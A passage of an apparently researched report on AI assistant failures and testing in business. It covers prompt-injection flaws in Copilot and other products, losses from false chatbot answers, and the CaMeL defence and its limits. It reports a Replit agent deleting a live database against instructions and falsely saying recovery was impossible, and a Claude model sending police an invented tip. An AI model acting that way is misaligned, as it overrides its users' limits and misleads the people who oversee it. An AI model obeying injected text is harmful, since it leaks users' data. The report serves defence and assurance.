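An independent researcher describes several other flaws in the business and consumer versions of Copilot in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. Microsoft has patched them. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, reports that a malicious document gave researchers at the data security company Rubrik continuing control of a victim's Copilot session. They could send requests, read the answers and decide what to ask next. An attacker with this control can find out what the mailbox contains, rather than having to anticipate it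 when writing a single planted instruction.

### Flaws in other vendors' products

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. Varonis found that a single click could make Atlassian's AI assistant leak data, and named the flaw RovoBlast. The assistant can connect to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack, so a company could fully patch Microsoft's Copilot and still expose its Microsoft 365 files through another vendor's assistant.

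In May 2026 the security company Rewterz listed a flaw in an extension for Anthropic's Claude that exposed data in Gmail and Google Drive, but the headline did not give the cause. TechRadar reported experts' warning that attackers could hijack the tool for building workplace agents in OpenAI's ChatGPT. These cases and the dozen earlier products that Willison had in mind make it unlikely that the problem is limited to Microsoft.

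Published flaws are weak evidence of which vendor is safest. Copilot has a long list of them partly because so many businesses use it, which makes it an attractive target for researchers. Microsoft also publishes more than it has to. According to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026), Microsoft disclosed three other critical Copilot flaws in May 2026, all already fixed on its servers, in line with a policy of openness about its cloud services. A vendor that fixed the same three flaws silently would have fewer published flaws but an equally vulnerable product, so a buyer who compares vendors by that count would penalise openness.

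### Evidence of real attacks

Researchers found the flaws in all four main cases, and none of the reports names a victim. Microsoft runs the servers, so its statement that it found no evidence of EchoLeak being exploited carries some weight, but Varonis and Cato can report only what they and their customers have seen. Statements that no harm was found also tend to get stronger as people repeat them. The introduction to Faisal's article says Microsoft reported that no customers were affected, but the body says only that Cato knows of none and that Microsoft says customers need to take no action.

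These attacks are also hard to detect. Varonis writes that the request that carried data out in CoSnitch looked the same on the network as Copilot's other web requests. Varonis sells monitoring software and has an interest in saying so, but the technical point is sound, since Copilot was using a normal function. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators would notice one successful theft in 20. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a record with no known thefts would then be compatible with up to about 60 of them. Nobody outside Microsoft is in a good position to estimate the real detection rate.

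Some reports make the evidence of real attacks look stronger than it is. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". Windows Central gave its article on SearchLeak, *A "critical" Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* (Okemwa, 2026), a second headline beginning "Attackers tricked Copilot". In both cases, the attackers were security researchers who reported their findings to Microsoft.

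The same confusion can affect statistics. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), has an AI-generated summary which says that the flaw "allowed attackers" to steal emails and authentication codes. The flaw did make this possible, but a reader could easily think a theft had occurred. Anyone who uses such a database to estimate how often injection causes harm has to check each entry to separate demonstrations from attacks.

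In at least one reported case, criminals manipulated a deployed assistant. Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026) mentions in passing that in early June 2026 attackers tricked Meta's AI support into giving them access to some of Instagram's largest accounts. The account is second-hand and does not explain the trick. If the attackers overrode the assistant's instructions, this was direct prompt injection, but they may have just lied about owning the accounts.

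Better evidence would have to distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. A survey of public web pages could count hidden instructions addressed to AI models, but some would be jokes or researchers' tests, and the count would not show whether any assistant had followed them. A vendor's logs can show how often its detector raised an alarm, but they include false alarms and omit the attacks the detector missed, which matter most. To confirm an incident, investigators need the hostile text, a record of what the model did with it, and evidence that data or money moved.

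The researchers' findings are biased toward large vendors and successful attacks. Rewards for reported flaws and the publicity of breaking a famous product draw researchers to large vendors, so a small supplier's invoice assistant may have no published flaws because nobody has looked for them. The reports on the four main cases do not give the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot use them to calculate success rates like those from laboratory experiments.

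Several of the companies that found these flaws also sell protection. Varonis ends its report on CoSnitch with an offer of a product demonstration, and Cato sells AI security and attack testing. Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaws, and the independent researcher found similar ones, so the companies' commercial interest gives little reason to doubt that the flaws existed. It is a better reason to be cautious about claims of how likely or damaging attacks will be. Varonis predicts that flaws like SearchLeak "will become the backbone of enterprise attacks", but offers no data on how often criminals have used one.

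## Case reports: losses from false outputs

Victims of false outputs are easier to find than victims of injection attacks, because people complain when they lose money after a wrong answer, and a few sue.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. A chatbot on the site said that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets for both directions, then applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused because it did not allow retroactive claims.

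Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and won in February 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

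Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The "separate entity" idea was Rivers' paraphrase, though retellings often attribute it to the airline, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) does. The airline's own argument was broader and would have covered a human employee too.

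The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and the ruling contains two that anyone can find with a calculator. It lists tickets at $794.98 and $845.38 but gives their total as $1,630.36, which is $10 too low, and it states one of the reduced fares $10 too high. On the ruling's own figures, Moffatt should have received $20 more.

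A single test case asking whether the discount could be claimed after travel should have been enough to find the chatbot's error, since the airline had already published the correct answer, which was no. The ruling found that Air Canada did not take reasonable care, but it does not record what tests the airline ran. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims.

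The case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had used, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, when few companies had language models answering customers. The chatbot may have repeated a sentence an employee had written. If so, correcting that sentence would have fixed the answer for everyone, which would not work for a hallucination.

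### How far the ruling reaches

The type of chatbot matters much less for legal responsibility. Rivers held that it makes no difference whether information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A company that replaces a scripted chatbot with a language model can therefore expect the same reasoning to apply.

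But the decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. In a post to a law discussion list (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it low-level and "rather superficially analyzed", though probably the first of many. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence.

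The ruling also leaves two defences open. First, Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but did not supply them, so Rivers never had to decide whether such terms would work. Second, the standard was reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and still produced a rare false answer could argue that it had met the standard. Rivers did not indicate how much testing would be enough, because the airline offered no evidence of any. Showing reasonable care is more achievable than proving a service safe, and it gives companies a practical reason to keep records of their tests.

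If the assistant wrongly confirmed €21 a crate, the furniture maker's supplier could cite Moffatt. But the claimant in that case was a consumer with no reason to doubt the airline's website, while the supplier signed a contract that set the price at €12. The supplier would have a hard time showing that it reasonably relied on a chatbot's price instead of the one in its own contract.

Later commentary still starts from Moffatt. PYMNTS wrote in July 2026 that companies' legal exposure began with the case, and in October of that year *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) used it to introduce the same question for South Africa. A Georgia court reached a different result in 2025 in Walters v. OpenAI, but on different facts. ChatGPT had generated text for a journalist falsely claiming that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement,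 and Walters sued for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Warnings may therefore help the maker of a general chatbot. It is much less clear whether they would help an airline whose chatbot misstates its fares, since customers use that chatbot to find out the airline's rules.

### A support bot and a consultancy

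In April 2025 some users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One wrote to the company and received an email signed "Sam" that cited a new policy allowing only one device per subscription. The policy did not exist, and Sam was an AI support bot. Users complained online, and several said they were cancelling. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised, said the company was investigating whether a security change had caused the logouts, and promised to label AI replies.

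This error was harder to catch than the one at Air Canada because companies do not publish lists of the policies they lack, so no page on Cursor's website contradicted the answer. A human or automatic reviewer would have had to check whether any document supported the claim and treat the lack of one as a failure. Nobody at Cursor appears to have reviewed the email before it went out. The invented policy also gave customers a false explanation for what was probably a software fault. If they had believed it and stopped complaining, Cursor could have taken longer to fix the fault.

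Deloitte's Australian firm charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. People reviewed the report, but it still cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false citations after the report came out in 2025. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

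In this case a reliable check was easy, since anyone can look up a reference. The report went through a consultancy and a government department before publication, and evidently neither looked up every reference. Both probably read the report for its argument, and a correctly formatted reference list gives a reader no reason to stop and check. The department's loss was also greater than the refund, because it could no longer be sure which other parts of the report someone had checked.

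### Invented cases in court

Language models also invent citations in court filings, where the other side has every reason to look them up. On 11 August 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ruled in the case of a man who had represented himself in a dispute over the division of assets after his divorce. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026), he cited four nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. The court ordered him to pay his ex-wife $1,000.

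The check worked in this case, in that the man consulted a lawyer and learned that the decisions were not real, but he left them in the arguments he filed. A check that only informs someone is no use if that person goes ahead anyway, and the furniture maker's clerk can likewise ignore a warning next to the payment button.

In all of these disputes except Walters, whoever passed on the false statement bore the cost. Air Canada, Cursor and Deloitte paid for what they had told customers, the Quebec man paid for what he had told the court, and none of them passed the cost on to the maker of the model. A company that buys a model should assume that its customers will seek compensation from it first, and should check whether its contract lets it recover anything from the supplier.

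### Agents that act on false statements

An agent can do damage without anyone relying on its answers, and its false statements can then make the damage harder to repair.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. Although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

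The ban on changes was only text in the prompt, so it influenced the model but did not remove its access to the database. The agent was also the only source for the claim that recovery was impossible. If Lemkin had accepted that claim, the loss would have become permanent. An agent's account of its own work is another model output, so someone has to check it against the system it describes.

A test at Anthropic in July 2026 went wrong in a similar way, although no business lost money. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about a murder.

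The model invented the text of the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as recalling someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description. Anthropic says the model was apparently producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since the task was to make up examples, but the police received the same text either way.

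The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but according to Anthropic they "did not rule out form submissions". Lists of everything a model must not do are usually incomplete, as this one was.

The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The spam filter was the only check that worked, and it belonged to the police, not Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and alerted the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay occurred because nobody was reading the records that each action left at both ends.

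Anthropic took responsibility for the model's actions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company grouped the police tip with other cases in which Claude had submitted forms, exploited basic software flaws or got around restrictions, and said that all had "minimal real-world impact". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) adds that the disclosures prompted the US government to warn AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built new tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. Testing against known cases is a sensible regression test, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones, because the developers already knew the cases when they built the tools.

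### Accidents and deliberate exploitation

None of these cases involved an attacker, as far as anyone has reported. Such false outputs can also become a security problem when someone deliberately causes or exploits them, for example by publishing malicious code under package names that models invent.

Suppose the supplier's bookkeeper keeps rewording a question about the crate price until the furniture maker's assistant confirms €21 on the twentieth try, and then presents that answer as an agreement. The output is as false as the one Moffatt received, but the legal position is very different because the bookkeeper did not rely on it in good faith. The furniture maker would have to prove that. A screenshot of the last answer looks like an honest customer's evidence, but only the full log shows the nineteen earlier attempts.

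Each customer misled by Air Canada's chatbot could claim only a difference in fares, but someone who looks for a false promise can pick the most expensive one, as with injected invoices.

### Why case reports cannot give a rate

One good case report is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and often to identify the missing check. A company can turn each of the cases above into a test in an afternoon. But the reports are a poor basis for estimating how often such failures happen, because they omit the conversations that went well and cover few of those that went badly.

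Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 customers the same wrong answer. If one in 100 loses enough to complain, one in ten of those has a screenshot, and one in ten of those goes to a tribunal, the public record will contain one case. If customers were ten times as willing to sue, each case would represent 1,000 wrong answers. Moffatt had a screenshot and spent more than a year pursuing about $880, which most people would not do.

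The record is also biased towards errors that hurt someone able to notice them. A customer who receives too large a refund has no reason to complain, and neither does an overpaid supplier. The furniture maker's overpayment would become a case report only if the company found it and chose to publish it. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. A rise in reported incidents may therefore mean that models are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that companies have started to look for errors.

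## Surveys and code studies: how organisations test these services

Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence that it had tested its chatbot, and companies seldom publish their test records. Most of what is known about ordinary practice comes from researchers who interviewed developers or read the tests in open-source projects.

### What developers report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Of those surveyed, 86 were working on an agent already in use or in a pilot. Only 31 of them answered a question about how they checked the agent's output, which allowed more than one answer. Of these 31, 74% said that people checked it, 52% used another language model and 42% used rules in code. With so few answers, even in a random sample the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about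 57% to 86%.

The sample was not random either. The researchers found respondents through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, and advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. The survey answer "People check it" could also describe either an expert who reads every contract or a clerk who clicks a button.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results. They compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the running system. The interviewed teams also prioritised output quality over security, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

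van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models. Twelve started with "vibe checks", which means trying the product informally to see whether the answers feel right. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and three had a model score the answers. At Microsoft, according to a study they summarise (26 interviews and 332 survey responses), teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing.

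Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. One interviewee's team measured how well answers were grounded in the customer's documents, but nobody would say what they would do if the score came out at 0.5. A low score could come from the prompt, the search, the model or a setting, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone what to change.

User feedback has a different weakness, which is that users may approve of wrong output. A researcher who worked on voice controls for cars described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request, and the user was delighted by what the engineers considered a bug. A clerk could easily give a thumbs up to a fluent note about an invented tax rise.

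### What the tests in open-source agents cover

Open-source code lets researchers see how developers test without relying on what developers remember doing. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 39 toolkits for building agents and 439 applications built with them. The researchers classified a sample of 759 tests by hand. More than 70% of the testing effort went into ordinary code, such as the tools an agent calls and the workflow that connects them. Less than 5% went into the part where the model plans what to do, and about 1% of tests involved the prompts.

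One per cent of this sample is only about eight tests, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the imbalance is far too large to be chance. The selection also favours careful projects, because its last step excluded 705 of 1,144 active applications for having fewer than two test files. However, a single test can cover 1,000 invoices, and some teams may keep such tests outside the public code, so the number of tests is only a rough guide to how much checking a team does.

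Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked at 157 popular open-source agents:

| Type of test in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests, such as whether a browser agent stays off prohibited sites | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
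| Tests specifically for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

In 148 of these projects, the model could cause commands to run on the user's computer. The study recorded only whether a test existed, so the eight projects with injection tests may still be vulnerable to injection.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how good the existing tests were in ten widely used agents, concentrating on the ordinary code that handles the model's output, for example by extracting fields from it or choosing which tool to run. On average the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. When the researchers planted small faults, the tests caught 34% of them. Kimi Code did best, with 93% of lines covered and 71% of faults caught, and RD-Agent did worst, with 5% and 4%.

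These low figures are hard to blame on the unpredictability of language models, because a tester can replace the model with a stand-in that always returns the same text. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes this method. For the invoice assistant, the stand-in could return a verdict with no amount, or an amount with the decimal point in the wrong place, and the tester would check that the payment form rejects it. When Xiong and colleagues generated tests for this kind of code automatically, they found 122 faults, 88 of them previously unknown. Their tool detected only 43 of 250 faults that developers had already recorded, but the best rival tool detected two.

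### Example questions, hired attackers and monitoring

To test the model itself, many teams build a "golden set", a fixed collection of questions with answers that experts have approved. Pan and colleagues interviewed five teams that had one. One team wrote its set from scratch, and the other four assembled theirs from material such as logs and support tickets. Teams typically add real questions from users over time. Two teams in fields without public data needed months to collect and label theirs. A golden set is good for detecting when something has become worse, but it cannot represent questions that nobody has asked yet.

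Some companies also hire a red team, people who try to make the service misbehave. As in public attack contests, a company learns the most from the attacks that succeed, and it can add those to its regression tests.

Monitoring after release covers real use, including questions testers didn't anticipate, but some errors take a long time to appear. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and its developers learn of some mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that monitoring tools are often separate from the test suite, so somebody has to turn each logged failure into a test by hand.

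There is little evidence of what teams do when a supplier changes the model. One team told Pan and colleagues that it kept old models running beside the new ones, because an upgrade can break prompts and workflows tuned to the old model's behaviour. Others avoided training their own version of a model, partly because they would have to repeat the training after each upgrade. Keeping the old model works only while the supplier still offers it, and does not help with unannounced changes. A team without tests for its prompts would probably learn of such a change from its users.

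### Scoring by another model

A language model can score thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few. Researchers usually test such a judge by counting how often it agrees with people, but this percentage can mislead. Suppose 95 of 100 invoice notes are correct. A judge that approves everything agrees with a careful reviewer 95% of the time and never catches an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

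κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that approves everything, both agreement figures are 0.95, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Model judges do best when they apply narrow criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests the design of software specifications, a single model judgment matched a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria (κ = 0.74), about as often as two human reviewers matched each other (89.6%, κ = 0.75). *LexRubric* (2026) reports 79% agreement (κ = 0.59) between its judge and experts on legal tasks with a detailed scoring guide.

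Across 13 healthcare studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement between language-model judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a vendor can report a much higher figure by choosing the first comparison. The weakest results come from *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where the judges' scores for reasoning about human-rights cases had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. The three human reviewers also barely agreed with one another, so the judges had no clear standard to match.

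Adding more judges does not always improve agreement with humans. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three models on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote agreed with the human consensus about as well (κ = 0.74) as the best single model did (κ = 0.75). In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research ethics, the model judges agreed with each other on 96% of decisions, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the human consensus on only about 91%. The two percentages come from different samples, but they suggest that the judges share some errors.

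A judge's reliability can also depend on who wrote the answer. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a model could stand in for an expert in grading solutions to German legal problems. The model passed for solutions written by people but failed for those written by language models. Only a few reviewers took part, so the result is tentative. It still matters because companies mostly want judges for text that models wrote.

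These errors are accidental, and such agreement figures do not measure what happens when someone tries to fool the judge. The judge can probably be fooled, because it is a language model and reads text that others have influenced. The CV-scoring system in David C's example is such a judge, and the candidate's hidden line is addressed to it. The furniture maker's judge cannot check the price from the assistant's note alone, but if it reads the invoice, it also reads the bookkeeper's hidden passage.

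All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts read the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, nobody would discover when the judge had given a high score to an answer it had misjudged.

### A test framework for regulated software

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, organises these methods into a plan for fields such as healthcare and finance. It is based partly on experience with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. The framework assigns tests to six risks:

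| Risk | Main tests | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Golden sets; checks of answers against retrieved documents | Reviewing new subject areas |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant should refuse | Judging subtle cases |
| Privacy and security failures | Made-up personal data planted to see whether it leaks; injection tests; checks of logs | Reviewing unusual cases |
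| Bias | Pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as a patient's age | Interpreting the differences |
| Instability after a change | A frozen set of tests rerun on every new version | Deciding whether to accept the version |
| Attacks and misuse | Red-team exercises; replays of successful attacks | Much of the search for new attacks |

Zhou ranks risks by their consequences. Features that influence clinical work or reach sensitive data get the most tests, while those that only rephrase documentation may get a few tests plus monitoring. Likewise, a change of model supplier might require the full regression tests and a red-team exercise, while a small edit to the prompt might need only some of the tests.

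The framework has no numerical ranking or pass marks. Zhou tells organisations to set their own thresholds and to decide beforehand what happens when a test fails. This advice would have helped the team with the score of 0.5. The checklist is sensible, but nobody has yet tested across several organisations whether it reduces incidents.

Zhou also lists the risks that remain after all the tests: new attacks will keep appearing, bias may exist in untested situations, and hallucination checks can fail when the source documents are themselves ambiguous, incomplete or biased. For decisions with serious consequences, the framework therefore treats the model's output as advice that a person must verify.

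### Acceptance testing in an enterprise database project

In acceptance testing, a customer agrees on criteria in advance and takes the product only if it meets them. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test based on a real project, in which a human engineer had spent four months building a system that turns plain-English questions into database queries. The Oracle researchers had AI agents attempt the same job.

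First the agents had to question a simulated customer to find out what the customer needed. Overall, the fifteen models tested captured 60% of the requirements that the opening request had left out. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, captured about 82%. The agents also left 21% of the facts the customer disclosed out of their final documents. One Grok 4.7 run captured 82% of the requirements but omitted the limits on response time, so a test suite built from its document would have had no test for speed.

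Four of the models then built the system, each in two ways. The finished system had to meet three criteria:

- It answers at least 60% of the questions in Spider, a public benchmark, correctly.
- At most 10% of its queries for 100 real questions from the customer are invalid.
- It responds within 15 seconds in at least 90% of cases.

Only two of the eight runs met all three. The human engineer's system also met them, scoring 80% on Spider and producing six invalid queries. Runs failed most often on the real questions, where four exceeded the limit. One Grok 4.7 run scored 76% on Spider but produced 13 invalid queries on the customer's own questions, a problem that the benchmark had not revealed.

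A pass was weaker evidence than it looks. One of the two successful systems had nine invalid queries out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. GPT-6.1 Sol built the other. In a reliability check of six runs of that model, three in each of the two ways, only three runs finished the training and only one met every criterion.

Under the three criteria, a system that gets 40% of the benchmark questions wrong would be acceptable. A valid query can still return the wrong figures, and none of the criteria covers hostile text. The test rejected six inadequate systems, as the customer needed, but it was never meant to show that an accepted system was safe.

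### What testing is still for

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes testing from assurance. Testing compares what a system does under chosen conditions with what it should do, while assurance combines test results with analysis and other evidence that the system has a required property. The furniture maker can still use tests to find faults in the code around the model, notice when an update makes verdicts worse, choose between two models and estimate how often honest invoices will get the wrong verdict. To argue that a supplier's text cannot cause a large payment, it needs other evidence, such as a limit in the payment system.

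Quality assurance therefore still has a use, but its purpose has changed. Van der Maden and colleagues go further and argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, not a failure of method. Their argument is convincing for a chatbot's tone, because no one can write down every requirement for it. But it is a poor excuse for having no specific tests for injection or similar attacks, as in the 149 open-source agents, or for leaving the code that handles model output untested, because developers already have methods for testing both.

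The teams that Pan and colleagues studied do not seem to treat their tests as proof. Of the surveyed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and some of the interviewed teams let their agents read live systems but not change them.

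## Safeguards that limit what a wrong output can do

A team that lets its agent read live systems but not change them only has to show that a wrong output cannot do much harm, not that the model never goes wrong. Developers know how to check this because it depends mostly on permissions and ordinary code.

### The privilege rule

David C quotes a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The supplier's bookkeeper may send the furniture maker an invoice and ask for payment, but may not release the payment, change bank details or read a rival's quote. The model may not do those things either while the invoice is in its prompt, so even a completely successful injection gains the bookkeeper very little.

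If the assistant puts the day's 20 invoices into one prompt, the rule lets it do only what every one of the 20 suppliers may do. No supplier may see another's prices, so the assistant could not look up any supplier's prices. It therefore has to read each invoice in a separate prompt. If it saves a line from an invoice in the supplier's file, the rule also applies to any later prompt that includes that line.

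The rule makes many assistants useless if it is applied strictly. Anyone can send an email, so an assistant that reads email would have only the privileges of a stranger. The usual solution is to split the system so that one part reads the stranger's text and another part keeps the privileges.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" design, which uses two models. I will call them the planner, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and the reader, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL handles a request:

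1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice assistant, the program might fetch an invoice, get its unit price, compare that with the contract, and then either prepare a payment or put the invoice on hold.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When a step requires understanding the invoice, the interpreter calls the reader and stores the answer as a value. The planner does not see it.
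3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. It also keeps track of which values went into which others, so an amount calculated from the invoice still counts as coming from the invoice.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that looks at the tool, the values passed to it and their labels. The policy allows the call or refuses it.

The fixed program prevents a hidden passage in the invoice from adding a step, such as emailing a rival's quote to the bookkeeper. But the passage can still change a value that the program uses, such as an account number, and the labels and policies are meant to prevent that. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Under this rule, the furniture maker could not pay an amount read from an invoice, even a genuine one. The program would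 have to calculate the amount from the company's own records.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central property, control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a branch. A hidden passage might therefore change "hold" to "prepare a payment", because the plan contains both, but could not make the assistant register a new bank account.

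Untrusted text cannot cause any action that is missing from the plan or that the policy refuses. This guarantee, which no text filter offers, holds for every possible wording, even untested ones, because it does not depend on how the model reacts to the text.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses designs of this type and finds that an injection can only make an answer wrong, not add a tool call. A wrong answer can still do a lot of damage. If a buyer asks for a summary of four suppliers' offers, for example, hidden text from one supplier could make the summary praise that supplier and misstate a rival's delivery times. The assistant would make exactly the planned calls, and no policy would block them. The policies would not catch a hallucinated delivery time either, because the labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true.

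The guarantee also depends on people marking the right things as trusted. A clerk who pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into the request gives untrusted text directly to the planner. If suppliers can edit their own entries in the company's supplier file, that file contains untrusted text even if it is marked as trusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure between agents. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner then added an email with the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent's own guarantee still held. They prove that, under a mild assumption,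 every hierarchy of such agents with an untrusted tool has this weakness. They fixed it by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor's guarantee covers the whole chain or only each agent in it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL comes with no proof that its labels catch every flow of information, and gives examples of subtler leaks, in which information escapes through a branch that the program does not take. Suppose the plan sends the supplier a standard reminder if a rival's quote is above €12, and otherwise sends nothing. The reminder contains none of the quote's text, so it may carry no warning label, but a supplier who knows the plan can tell from receiving no reminder that the rival quoted €12 or less. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* constructs a comparable case and concludes that labels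 that follow data but not branches are not enough for every plan. Each such leak reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but that may be enough for a supplier negotiating a price.

Nikolaou and colleagues object that CaMeL checks each tool call only just before it runs, and has no natural way to express a rule such as "every invoice on hold must eventually reach a clerk". Their extension translates the plan into a simplified model and checks such rules against it before any tool runs. If a rule fails, the planner gets an example of the failure and can try to repair the plan. Because the model is simplified, the check can reject some safe plans.

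### What CaMeL costs

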